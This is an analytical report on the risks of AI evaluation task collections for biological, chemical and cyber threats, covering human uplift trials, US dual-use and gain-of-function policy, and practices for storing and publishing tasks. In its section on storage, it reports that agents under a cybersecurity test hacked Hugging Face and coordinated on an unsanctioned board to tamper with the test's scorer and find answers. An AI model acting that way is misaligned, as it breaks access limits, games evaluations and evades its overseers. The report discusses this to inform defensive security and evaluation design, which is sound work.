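A domain could fail this strict standard and still show some uplift. In the chemical domain, for example, people who revised their plans with the model improved them on operational measures but not on technical ones. The control group did not return for a second day, so some of the improvement may have come from four more hours of work. An attacker might well use a collection as a checklist for an existing plan, so a study of collections should include a control group that revises its plans without the tasks.

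The paper also offers some evidence about $s_0$, the chance of success without help, from a database of past plots in which the plotters apparently intended to release a harmful agent. Of 387 chemical plots, 11 caused 100 or more casualties. None of the 89 biological plots did, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. A reviewer who assumes 3% will estimate roughly thirty times as much harm from the same collection as one who assumes 0.1%, even if they agree on how much the collection multiplies the chance of success.

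Other plan-writing trials have been much smaller. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues list its uplift ratios as 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, but give no statistical test.

Anthropic ran another trial for its Claude Mythos Preview model in 2026. Biologists with PhDs wrote a difficult laboratory protocol, and graders checked for 18 kinds of error, any of which would have made the protocol fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such errors, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. An earlier group using the still older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, but it had four days instead of three. With groups this small, chance or a minor change in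 conditions can easily affect the averages more than the difference between two models does.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people used either the company's new model or an existing one, Kimi K3. Nine of the ten people with the new model scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi, so the trial could hardly have detected a difference. By the formula above, if one group of ten had a 30% success rate, the other would need a rate of about 88% for the trial to reliably detect the difference. Comparing the new model with an existing one was still a good choice, and a study of collections should likewise measure what the collection adds for people who already have a capable model.

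The effects are clearer on questions and computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Access to several models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, while accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5.

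On one of the eight sets, the models made no clear difference. People without models scored 58%, and people with them scored 53%. The researchers had given all participants the key scientific paper for that set. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left participants with the task of reading the source instead of searching for it. If so, part of a model's value lies in finding the right source, and a well-chosen collection might provide some of the same help. This evidence is weak because it comes from one set of tasks, the models did not have the paper, and the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions.

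Trials in real laboratories have found smaller effects. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices had eight weeks to carry out five laboratory tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). A later analysis of all five tasks together estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

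*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, used a harmless laboratory task, and a study of collections should do the same. The results leaned towards the people with AI, but only ten people took part.

The larger trial shows that people can know what a step must achieve and still be unable to do it. Hong and colleagues told every participant the goal of each task but gave them no instructions, and only 9 of the 153 finished the core sequence. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) attributes this only partly to a lack of manual skill. In one task, participants had to choose the right components from a bank of 17. Of the 60 people in the model group who ordered any materials, 56 ordered the right components, but many also ordered wrong ones, and 27 of the 60 used an incorrect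 combination. Another four chose correctly but used the wrong method. Of the 29 who could still have succeeded, 12 did.

An attacker with an unchecked collection faces the same sorting problem. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models often gave incorrect advice, but that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records. METR (2026) reports that the trial's main result, the lack of a significant effect, surprised most of them. A reviewer should therefore be careful with any expert's guess about how much a collection would help an attacker.

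Replacing such guesses with measurements is expensive. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR notes, however, that most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model for participants to use is straightforward. A study of plans for restoring clocks could be done without a laboratory but would need about three times as many people.

### From a model to a static list

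All of these trials test access to a model, as do the ten other studies that Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues compare with their own. No published study appears to have given people a compiled list of tasks and measured how much it helped. The results for models do not transfer directly to a list, and they could overstate or understate how much it would help an attacker.

A model can respond to what its user is doing. Zhang and colleagues estimated that access to models increased the share of responses in which someone corrected a major error by 37 percentage points, although the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 67. They think these corrections may explain more of the improvement than the models' explanations do. A static list can't correct a reader's mistake, and at most it can include an answer for readers to compare with their own. Access to models also increased the share of responses with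 a list of resources by 16 points, and a static list can provide that kind of help more easily.

The trials also gave the control groups some of the organization that a collection might add. In the study by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, everyone saw a sample plan beforehand and filled in a form that led them through each phase of the attack. Hong and colleagues had already divided the laboratory work into five tasks. These trials can't show how much an outline of the steps helps, because everyone had one.

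A list of good questions may help even an attacker who has a model able to write such a list, because the questions may make the model more useful. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that Mythos 5.1 tends to accept whatever framing a user supplies, so it gives weak answers to weak questions. Fellows with scientific training who tried to get dangerous help from it had to rely on their own expertise to ask questions that produced useful information. A novice could make up for some of that missing expertise by copying questions from a well-made collection. This advantage may be shrinking, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models handle poor prompts much better than mid-2025 models did.

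The same system card describes the closest thing to a test of a compiled set, but the user was a model. Anthropic gave several models a biological design task and eight reports on earlier attempts, with their scores, and told the models to improve on those approaches. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure than it had without the reports, and earlier models did better on all but one. However, the models with reports also had 24 hours to run their tools instead of two, and could process twice as much text. The reports were also complete, graded attempts, which are much more informative than questions.

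Anthropic would have to give some models the larger budget without any reports to measure what the reports contributed, and give others the same reports without the scores to measure what the grading contributed. Running the three-group experiment on models would also be a cheap way to find faults in the design before recruiting 489 people. It would probably underestimate the effect on novices, because a capable model already knows much of what novices would learn from the organized set.

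## Whether dual-use research rules cover such a collection

A team that concludes its collection would help an attacker may still not know whether any rule requires it to consult someone before generating or sharing the tasks. For biology, the most relevant rules seem to be those for dual-use research of concern (DURC), life-science research done for good ends whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. A new federal policy replaced the US rules in July 2026. Officials designed both mainly around work with biological agents, and neither fits a set of test questions very well.

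### What the older rules reviewed

In *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, written for the US Congress, Shea (2007) traced the rules to a worry that research meant to improve understanding and public health might produce results that could make biological weapons more effective. In 2004, a National Academies report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, recommended reviewing seven kinds of experiment before they were carried out. The government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which in 2007 proposed criteria for identifying dual-use research of concern (DURC).

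A 2012 policy had federal agencies review funded projects that involved both one of 15 listed agents or toxins and one of seven listed kinds of experiment. A 2014 policy gave universities and other institutions a similar duty. In May 2024, Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* reported that a third policy would subject more studies to special review, though it was narrower than an earlier proposal. The 2024 policy sorted the covered research into two categories. *NIH’s Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) explains that it barred federal funding for both categories in seven countries of concern.

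Under all these policies, reviewers examined projects or experiments involving a biological agent. A set of 4,000 questions involves no agent, so a university following the rules would normally have had no reason to submit it.

Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in *The New York Times* that the advisory board had discussed programs that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster. The 2024 policy encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computational models that could directly enable the design of dangerous agents. The discussion and the policy both addressed software that produces new designs, which is different from gathering published facts into a more convenient form.

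### Combined information in the 2007 guidance

The board's advice on publishing comes closer to addressing aggregation. NSABB's *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, excerpted from the board's 2007 proposals, lists questions for researchers to consider, including whether the information is novel, how much skill its misuse would take, whether it would need to be combined with other information to pose a threat and, if so, whether that other information is already available.

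That last check resembles $h(b \mid a)$ from the surprise party example, the harm of one item when the reader already has the other. Under the guidance, a finding that is harmless alone can count as a threat if everything else an attacker needs is already public. The board had therefore recognized, at least for a single finding, that reviewers should not judge information in isolation.

The review questions are harder to apply when nothing in the collection is a new finding. For the forty questions about the magician's vanishing act, the answer to "Is the information novel?" is no for the mirror, the trapdoor and the flash, but arguably yes for the running order. A reviewer could defend either answer for the whole set, depending on whether the information under review is the facts or their arrangement.

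The board also asks whether the information points out a vulnerability in public-health or safety preparedness, a question that fits some collections better. A collection of shuffled questions probably doesn't point one out, but a record of which dangerous tasks a widely available model performs well might.

The board intended these tools for research already identified as DURC, not for every abstract, poster or seminar, and it thought restrictions on scientific communication should be rare exceptions. A team can still use the questions. The board also noted that researchers communicate findings long before publication, such as in funding applications, staff training and talks with collaborators. By the same reasoning, the team in the opening case should consider the hazard before it sends a copy of the tasks to another evaluation group, even if it never publishes them.

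### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated July 20 and replaces the 2024 policy, along with the oversight described in the earlier ones. It has no DURC category. Its main category is dangerous gain-of-function research, which changes a biological agent in ways that make it more dangerous. The research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

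1. making the agent more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. making the agent resist treatment or prevention, or helping it evade detection;
4. making the agent more stable or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or reconstituting an extinct or eradicated agent.

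The older policies depended on lists of agents, while the new policy applies to any agent if the outcome and its consequences are serious enough. The new policy sorts research into four categories for funding.

| Category | What it covers | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Work with a biological agent that meets the outcome test and could have significant negative societal consequences | Prohibited |
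| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Work with a biological agent that could potentially lead to such an outcome and such consequences | Allowed only after an independent federal body reviews it |
| Research involving countries or entities of concern | Life-science research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or individual of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky international research | Life-science research that could pose a threat, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after a risk assessment |

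The policy binds federal funding agencies, institutions that receive federal money for life-science research, and the lead researchers who receive or apply for it. These institutions must check all their life-science research, including privately funded projects, against the four categories. Before applying for federal money, a lead researcher must decide whether the work is actual or potential dangerous gain-of-function research and attest to the answer in writing. If it may be either, the researcher and a local panel of at least five life-science experts must analyse the risks and benefits.

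The federal review body may audit up to a quarter of all negative attestations each year. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

### Where information hazards come in

The policy requires researchers who classify their work to consider "informational" risks, along with biological, physical, technological and epistemic ones. Its definition of significant negative societal consequences also allows for an information hazard, a term the policy does not define. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the federal office for health preparedness, lists safeguarding knowledge about high-risk experiments among the policy's benefits.

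A collection of tasks is not covered merely because the information in it is hazardous. To meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, a project must involve work with a biological agent, seek or seriously risk one of the seven outcomes, and be capable of significant negative consequences. An information hazard can satisfy the third condition, but the work must still be with an agent. Researchers must consider informational risks when deciding whether a project meets the definition, but this duty does not create a separate category for hazardous information.

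The policy also applies to a proposal that includes plans to create or modify an agent as a result of computer research, if the work would meet either gain-of-function definition. It does not prohibit purely computational research unless an entity of concern is involved, even if the researchers use software to design new forms of biological agents. Since the policy allows such design work, it would be odd to read it as prohibiting a list of questions about known agents.

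Work that is "not prohibited" may still require review, and the passage leaves open whether purely computational work could count as potential dangerous gain-of-function research. It probably could not, because that category also requires work with a biological agent. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) repeats the policy's wording on this point without resolving the question.

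One sentence in the policy could apply more directly to a collection: research institutions "will avoid public release of information compromising national security", or the safety and security of life-science research. The sentence isn't limited to gain-of-function research, and it could cover a compilation as easily as a single result. However, it comes at the end of a paragraph about oversight of research that isn't federally funded, and the policy gives no test for what compromises national security. A university's lawyers would probably want to consider the sentence before the university published a detailed collection.

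### Deadlines, guidance and criticism

Agencies were supposed to settle many of these questions in guidance, but the policy sets two deadlines for it. The opening section gives agencies 180 days, until January 16, 2027, to issue guidance specific to their missions. A later section gives funding agencies 120 days, until November 17, 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions. Institutions have until January 16, 2027, to set up their local panels.

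By mid-November, NIH, the main US funder of medical research, did not appear to have issued its guidance. Harvard Medical School was still telling institutions to watch for it in *Immediate*, a running list of changes to research rules with entries dated as late as November 16. The list mostly covers NIH, so it is weak evidence about other agencies. On July 28, NIH had said in a notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that it was working with the rest of the government to implement the policy. According to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), projects that NIH had already flagged as potential dangerous gain-of-function research stay suspended until the guidance and review mechanisms are ready.

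Two related documents have come out since July, and neither covers task collections. In August, NIH (2026) proposed a new biosafety policy for biomedical research in laboratories, and took comments until October 19. On November 5, the White House released a policy on orders for synthetic DNA and similar molecules. The policy requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence, according to the Congressional Research Service. This could make it harder for someone to act on what they learned from a collection, but it places no duty on whoever wrote the tasks.

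Under the July policy, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy will also convene an interagency group on biology and AI. The group's only assigned job is to monitor advances, though Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* calls it an oversight body. The policy sets no date for the group to meet and gives it no power to review projects. The group could still be a natural place to raise the question of task collections.

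Scientists have complained that the policy is vague. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, told a reporter that the ways agencies might implement it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to chill all kinds of research on infectious disease. Both remarks appear in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists.

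CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objected that broadly defined categories would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. ASPR presents the policy as a single, clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones.

The text supports the critics on at least one point besides the two deadlines. The funding table allows potential dangerous gain-of-function research after review, and researchers must submit a risk mitigation plan for that review. But the definition of a risk mitigation plan excludes plans for allowing such research. The plan may be meant to change the experiment until it no longer falls in the category, but readers shouldn't have to guess at that. A team applying the same text to a collection of questions would have to guess at much more.

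### A university with federal funding

Suppose a university that receives federal life-science grants uses a model to write the 4,000 tasks, all about pathogens. The university must check its life-science research against the four categories, no matter who pays for this project. But it first has to decide whether writing the tasks is life-science research. The definition covers research "pertaining to the study or use of living organisms" and includes bioinformatics. A project that measures what an AI model knows about organisms is mainly a study of the model, although a cautious compliance officer might still count it as life-science research.

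If it counts and the lead researcher applies for federal money, the researcher has to consider informational risks and attest to whether the project is actual or potential dangerous gain-of-function research. The project would almost certainly be neither, because nobody is working with an agent. The university would certify the application, and its duties under the gain-of-function rules would largely end there. Nobody would have to check the collection for linkage, estimate its coverage or compare it with what an attacker could already get.

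The possibility that a leak could eventually lead an attacker to one of the seven outcomes would usually not bring a collection under the policy. Even if "research with a biological agent" could be stretched to cover this case, the policy counts an outcome as potential only if experts would expect it with more than a trivial likelihood. It excludes outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely, as a successful attack following a leak would usually be.

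The answer could change if the team planned laboratory work to confirm a reference answer. The policy would apply to that work if it would create or modify an agent in one of the listed ways. Teams could overlook this because checking an answer looks like quality control rather than a new experiment.

The other change would be for an institution of concern to run part of the project abroad. The project would then lose the protection for purely computational work, and federal money could not pay for it if it counted as life-science research. The policy doesn't settle whether merely sending that institution a finished file would count as research involving it. The university would also need to check export controls, which are separate laws that the policy leaves in place.

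### A private AI company

The policy's definition of a research institution includes companies, but a company that receives no federal money for life-science research has no duties under the policy, even if it writes exactly the same tasks. Institutions without federal funding are "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight if they conduct research described in the funding table, and failure to do so may affect their eligibility for future grants and contracts. The table probably doesn't cover writing tasks, so even the encouragement doesn't clearly apply.

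An AI company with even a small federal grant for biology would therefore have to check all its life-science research, including work it paid for itself, while a company without such funding would have no such duty. If a company paid a federally funded university to write its tasks, the university's duties would also apply to the project. For a collection that involves no biological agent, though, the practical difference might be only some paperwork.

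According to a footnote, an interagency working group will explore further action on research that could produce dangerous gain-of-function, including privately funded research, but stopping all such work would require new legislation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States has no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with legal penalties, apart from a programme that covers certain agents and toxins. Congress has not broadly regulated AI either. For now, the company's own policies and contracts mostly determine whether anyone outside it reviews its collection.

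### A collection about chemistry or cyberattacks

The policy applies even less to a collection about cyberattacks, because that work involves no living organisms or biological agents. In chemistry, the policy can cover a laboratory project on a toxin that comes from living things, since its definition of biological agents includes such toxins, but it generally does not cover one on a purely synthetic poison, even if the poison is just as dangerous. This distinction matters mainly if a team plans experiments, because the tasks in the collection would be only questions.

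The new policy would probably not have prohibited the drug-design experiment that listed about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules, even if it had been in force at the time. The researchers made nothing in a laboratory, and most of the concern was about chemical weapons.

Many collections mix domains. An evaluation team might have 1,500 tasks about biology, 1,500 about cyberattacks and 1,000 about chemistry, with a shared labelling system and one summary report. A university's biosecurity panel might review the biology tasks and consider the rest outside its remit. Nobody would then be responsible for checking connections between domains, which a reviewer of any one domain is likely to miss. Other laws may apply to particular chemistry or cyber work, but this policy offers no guidance on the collection as a whole.

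### The World Health Organization's framework

International guidance is broader but isn't binding. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) advises governments, scientists, research institutions, funders and publishers. It covers misuse of knowledge as well as accidents, and it considers other fields that overlap with biology, including AI. A collection about pathogens would fit this framework more easily than the US definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The framework would give a team principles and questions to work through, but it sets no threshold for aggregation hazard and gives no outside body the power to make a decision.

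### Whether to extend the review

A short amendment could extend the US policy to task collections, for example by adding datasets that assemble knowledge about the seven outcomes. One reason to do so is that the policy has already shifted from listing agents to considering consequences. If a laboratory experiment and a dataset could help the same attacker to the same degree, it seems arbitrary to review only the experiment.

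An outside reviewer could also supply information that an AI company's staff may lack, such as who the attackers are and where they get stuck. The federal review body will include experts in biosecurity, cybersecurity and law enforcement, and intelligence agencies will be able to share what they know with it. A company also has an interest in deciding that the tasks are safe to share if it wrote them, needs them for a product release and wants other evaluators to trust its results.

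In an open letter quoted by Nextgov, signatories including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn that the knowledge barriers to obtaining biological weapons may erode. If lack of knowledge stops many attackers, it is reasonable to review collections that organize such knowledge. However, the signatories asked for mandatory screening of DNA orders, which catches attackers at a physical step regardless of where they got their knowledge.

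One argument against extending the rules to such collections is that this could hinder useful work. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute over new US rules for high-risk pathogen research, says US officials paused 40 projects in 2025 under the earlier order. About half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If reviewers applied a broad category to test questions as cautiously, evaluators might avoid the most informative ones, and developers would know less about what their models can do.

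Delay would be a problem even if every decision were correct. The federal body is supposed to finish a review within 90 days where practicable, while Gupta and colleagues' tool produced four sets of tests in a few days. A developer might have to choose between testing a new model with old tasks and delaying its release. An attacker with a downloaded model would avoid the delay by not submitting anything for review.

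Setting a threshold for when the rules should cover a collection is harder. Under the present rules, reviewers can look for an outcome, such as a biological agent that spreads more easily. A collection has no equivalent outcome, and the number of tasks in it is a poor substitute. The government's experience with classifying compilations suggests that reviewers would struggle to apply vague terms such as "substantially complete" consistently.

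Suppose, as an invented example, that evaluators submit 200 collections a year and four of them add serious danger. Reviewers catch three of the four but also wrongly flag one in ten of the others, or about 20. About 13% of the flagged collections would be dangerous, and the 20 mistakes could add up to 1,800 days of delay. That delay might be worth it to prevent a catastrophe, but not if the three dangerous collections would have given attackers little more than a downloaded model already does.

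The reviewers might also have the wrong expertise. The policy requires life-science experts on local panels, but it doesn't require anyone who understands how people build AI tests, what scoring code reveals, or what an attacker can already learn from a current model. The federal body may add experts in other areas, but it is designed around biology. Such a panel could read the 4,000 tasks, find the science familiar, and approve a collection whose main danger was in the table of models' scores.

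Adding every task collection to the present policy would probably be a mistake. Outside review is easier to justify for collections that include experts' ordering of the steps an attacker would take, reliable answers, or detailed results for each model than for raw questions that an attacker could generate. Before creating a new category, agencies could explain in their guidance whether "information compromising national security" includes a dataset of facts that are each public, and whom a university should ask when it isn't sure.

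## Deciding what to generate, store and publish

The dual-use rules usually leave evaluation teams to set their own limits on the task collections they make. This is easiest before the program runs, because a team doesn't have to review, protect or delete tasks it never generates.

### Limiting the scope

A written threat model limits the program's scope. The team describes the attacker, the attacker's goal and the steps where a model might help, then discards any task that doesn't belong to one of those steps. This matters most for a program that rewards novelty, because it might otherwise produce routes to harm that no attacker has considered.

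A set of tasks limited to the important steps is a better guide for an attacker than a broad set of the same size, and it can miss an ability that matters. The team would learn that its scope was too narrow if experts who questioned the model freely got a kind of dangerous help that none of the tasks measured. If the scope is too wide, the collection will contain whole groups of tasks whose scores nobody uses when deciding whether to release a model.

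### Knowing when to stop

A team runs these tests to make a decision, and past a certain point more tasks won't change it. Suppose the team has decided in advance that a score below 60% will count as strong evidence that a model lacks some ability. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting such tests, use this threshold in an example. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent tasks correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

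$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A model that scores 75% on 300 tasks is clearly above the threshold, because the margin of error is 4.9 percentage points. Using 3,000 tasks would shrink the margin to 1.5 points without changing the decision. A model that scores 62% is harder to judge, because the margin on 300 tasks is 5.5 points. The team would need about 2,260 tasks to reduce it to 2 points.

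The team can therefore generate tasks in batches, adding another only if the score is close to the threshold. It should fix the batch sizes beforehand and allow a wider margin, because checking the score repeatedly makes a misleading result more likely. The team also has to apply the formula to each verdict it needs. If it needs one for each of eight steps, 300 tasks provide only 37 or 38 per step, with a margin of about 14 points at a score of 75%.

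A team that already has a large collection can check whether it stopped generating tasks too late by redoing its past decisions with a random half of the tasks. If every decision stays the same, half the tasks were probably unnecessary. If adding one more batch reverses a decision, the team stopped too early.

### Asking about something nearby

Evaluators can also avoid the most dangerous questions and ask about related knowledge instead. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 such multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in *The WMDP Benchmark* (WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). They released the questions, which cost more than $200,000 to develop, because private tests were holding back research, especially on "unlearning", or removing dangerous knowledge from a model.

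The questions cover precursors, neighbors and components of the knowledge they are meant to measure. Suppose a bakery wants an exam that tests whether an apprentice could make its secret cake but doesn't reveal the recipe. A precursor question would ask about something the apprentice has to learn first, such as how sugar behaves when heated. A neighbor question would ask about the glaze on a similar but well-known cake, and a component question would ask about one part of the secret cake, such as how to set the filling.

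Questions about the components of a dangerous task need the most care in a large collection, because a set that covers every component comes close to describing the whole task. Questions about neighboring topics are safer, though a set that covers everything around one missing topic could draw attention to it.

Li and colleagues asked experts to flag sensitive questions and immediately removed any they flagged. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers helped assess whether publication complied with export controls. The team also left out some areas of biology that it thought nobody should list in public.

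The process removed 122 sensitive biology questions, which the researchers kept private and used to test whether the public questions were a good proxy. Two models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that they are. But with only 122 questions and a score of 65%, the margin of error is about 8 points, and both models date from 2023, so the match may not hold for much stronger ones.

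The main criticism of WMDP is that many of its questions resemble science quiz questions, as Ho and Berg (2025) write in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis from the research group Epoch AI. They suggest that this may be because the benchmark was designed to support unlearning. They find a test of practical troubleshooting in virology much more informative. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on that test's questions in their own specialties. Ho and Berg consider a low score on such benchmarks reassuring but a high score ambiguous.

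Li and colleagues had similarly said that a model that does well may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a sequence of steps. It may also have memorized the papers behind the questions, or be good at guessing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) dropped the biology questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. This removed about a third of the 1,273 questions in the version now in use, leaving 868.

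High scores are now common. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 78% to 86% on the biology questions for four downloadable models. In November 2026, Reflection was still using the 408 chemistry questions, but warned that differences in score don't directly establish differences in how useful models are for misuse.

Proxies have a practical advantage besides safety. Only one of those four models refused any questions, and it refused fewer than 2%, so a team may not need an unrestricted model to run the test. Proxies are therefore a sensible first screening. If a model does badly on them, the team can stop without writing anything more dangerous. This saves little work on the strongest models, which pass, but many developers also test smaller ones. The screening fails if models with similar proxy scores differ greatly on harder tasks.

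### Storing the parts separately

After generating the tasks, the team can give each one a random identifier and store the questions in one place, the answers and scoring code in another, and the success labels and any ordering of the tasks in a third. This helps only if different people control access to each place. If one account can open everything, anyone who steals its password gets the whole collection.

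Separation also slows the work. An analyst needs the scores and the ordering together to find out which step of an attack a model can help with. The team can run that analysis inside the restricted system and export only the result.

Test materials are a target even for people or AI agents with no interest in the subject. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that about 700 agents joined. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it, and some were looking for solutions to particular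 tasks. Teams should therefore keep answers and scoring code on systems the tested model cannot reach, and should not assume that it cannot reach a separate hosting site.

The chance of a leak also grows with the number of copies. Suppose each organization that holds the collection has a 2% chance per year of leaking it, independently of the others. Over three years, the chance of a leak is about 6% with one holder and about 26% with five. If the other four run their tests on the first holder's system, they can get results without creating four more copies.

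*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of monitoring access to sensitive biological data that would also work for tasks. A log records who opened what. Rate limits prevent anyone from downloading everything at once, and automatic monitoring can flag a user who opens an unusual combination of datasets. A data holder can also plant decoys, false records that no legitimate user has a reason to open.

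A team could include in each recipient's copy a few harmless invented tasks that appear in no other copy, and leave those tasks out of the scoring. If one of them appeared online, the team would know whose copy had leaked. An access log that nobody reads is a sign that access controls are failing, and so is a list of authorized users from which nobody is ever removed.

Discarded proposals are the easiest part to delete because the team has already decided not to use them. The main argument for keeping some, illustrated by Li and colleagues' 122 questions, is that a team can use the most dangerous rejects to check whether safer questions measure the same thing. But those rejects also form a short file of what the experts considered too sensitive. A team could keep a small sample offline for a specific test, set a date for deleting it, and delete the other rejects immediately, including the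 backups.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out what the group's member companies think a developer should share about biological tests. Under its precautionary approach, developers share information with a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't create a hazard.

The public tier includes the research question, the general scientific domain, the broad method, the main results and the study's limitations. It also includes examples of tasks, as long as they reveal nothing hazardous. A report on a benchmark should show one example question, with details redacted if necessary.

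Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and vetted researchers, can also see fully specified threat models and detailed methods and interpretations of the results. For the most severe threats, even the threat model should remain mostly private. Private datasets and specific weaknesses in models belong in the most restricted tier, available only to developers, evaluators and national security officials who need them for a decision.

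Under these tiers, the team in the opening case could publish an example or two but not its 4,000 tasks. Whether the team could give a copy to another evaluation group is less clear, because the collection could fall into either of the restricted tiers. A footnote says that evaluators may sometimes want to share private datasets through trusted networks, and the description of the middle tier mentions datasets containing hazardous knowledge.

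The results can also change the tier. The Frontier Model Forum advises against naming the tested model if the evaluation finds a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Developers could share the details more widely once they fix the weakness, or after a set period such as 12 months. Neither a fix nor a delay helps with copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

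### Reporting a test under STREAM

The STREAM standard covers what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological benchmarks in a model report. McCaslin and colleagues refined its 28 criteria with comments from 23 experts. Under these criteria, a developer should explain the threat model, state how many tasks it used, describe the scoring and say which results would show that the model has or lacks the ability being tested. Readers can grade the report by giving a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

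The report must also include at least one task with a sample answer. If these are sensitive, the developer may redact major parts. It can omit other sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party attests to what it saw. This arrangement suits a team with a hazardous collection, because outsiders get some assurance without getting the tasks.

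Redaction can still leave a task's structure visible. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' model examples, the dangerous specifics are missing, but a reader can see how many steps the answer has, roughly how long each part is and how difficult the question is compared with the rest. One such example reveals very little, but publishing 3,000 tasks redacted in the same way would reveal much of their structure.

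STREAM grades only the quality of the reporting, so a report could earn full marks even if the test were badly designed or the collection behind it were dangerous.

### Pooling results, as MLCommons does

The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, released in October 2026, has the most detailed release controls of these schemes. MLCommons publishes an overall grade for each of the eight models it tested. For each hazard category and each attack category, it publishes only results pooled across all eight. It withholds the prompts, the code and the record of which attack it applied to which question, but keeps the evidence for authorized auditors and researchers. So far, one member organization has reviewed how MLCommons implemented the attacks.

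MLCommons treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged the materials by the worst realistic harm they could do, not the harm it expected. For each hazard category, it considered how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether it was reversible, and whether the content had a lawful use. It also considered how sophisticated the likely attackers were and whether they mainly lacked information or physical materials. For the category covering weapons of mass destruction, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than pooled results.

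MLCommons has a separate reason to withhold detailed results for individual models in the other categories. A member organization argued that anyone publishing results this sensitive has an obligation to be accurate, and so should include margins of error. MLCommons couldn't yet calculate margins that accounted for errors in its automatic scoring, and it had started from only 24 questions per category.

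Pooling results across models protects well against the danger from success labels, because an average doesn't reveal any single model's rate. If eight models give unsafe answers 20% of the time on average, all of them might be near 20%, or one might be at 90% and the others at 10%. Repeated releases can undo this protection. If a later report adds a ninth model, leaves the other eight unchanged and gives an average of 28%, a reader can calculate that the ninth model's rate is $9 \times 28 - 8 \times 20 = 92\%$. Before publishing new averages, a team should check what readers could work out by comparing them with the old ones.

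### Graded access to data

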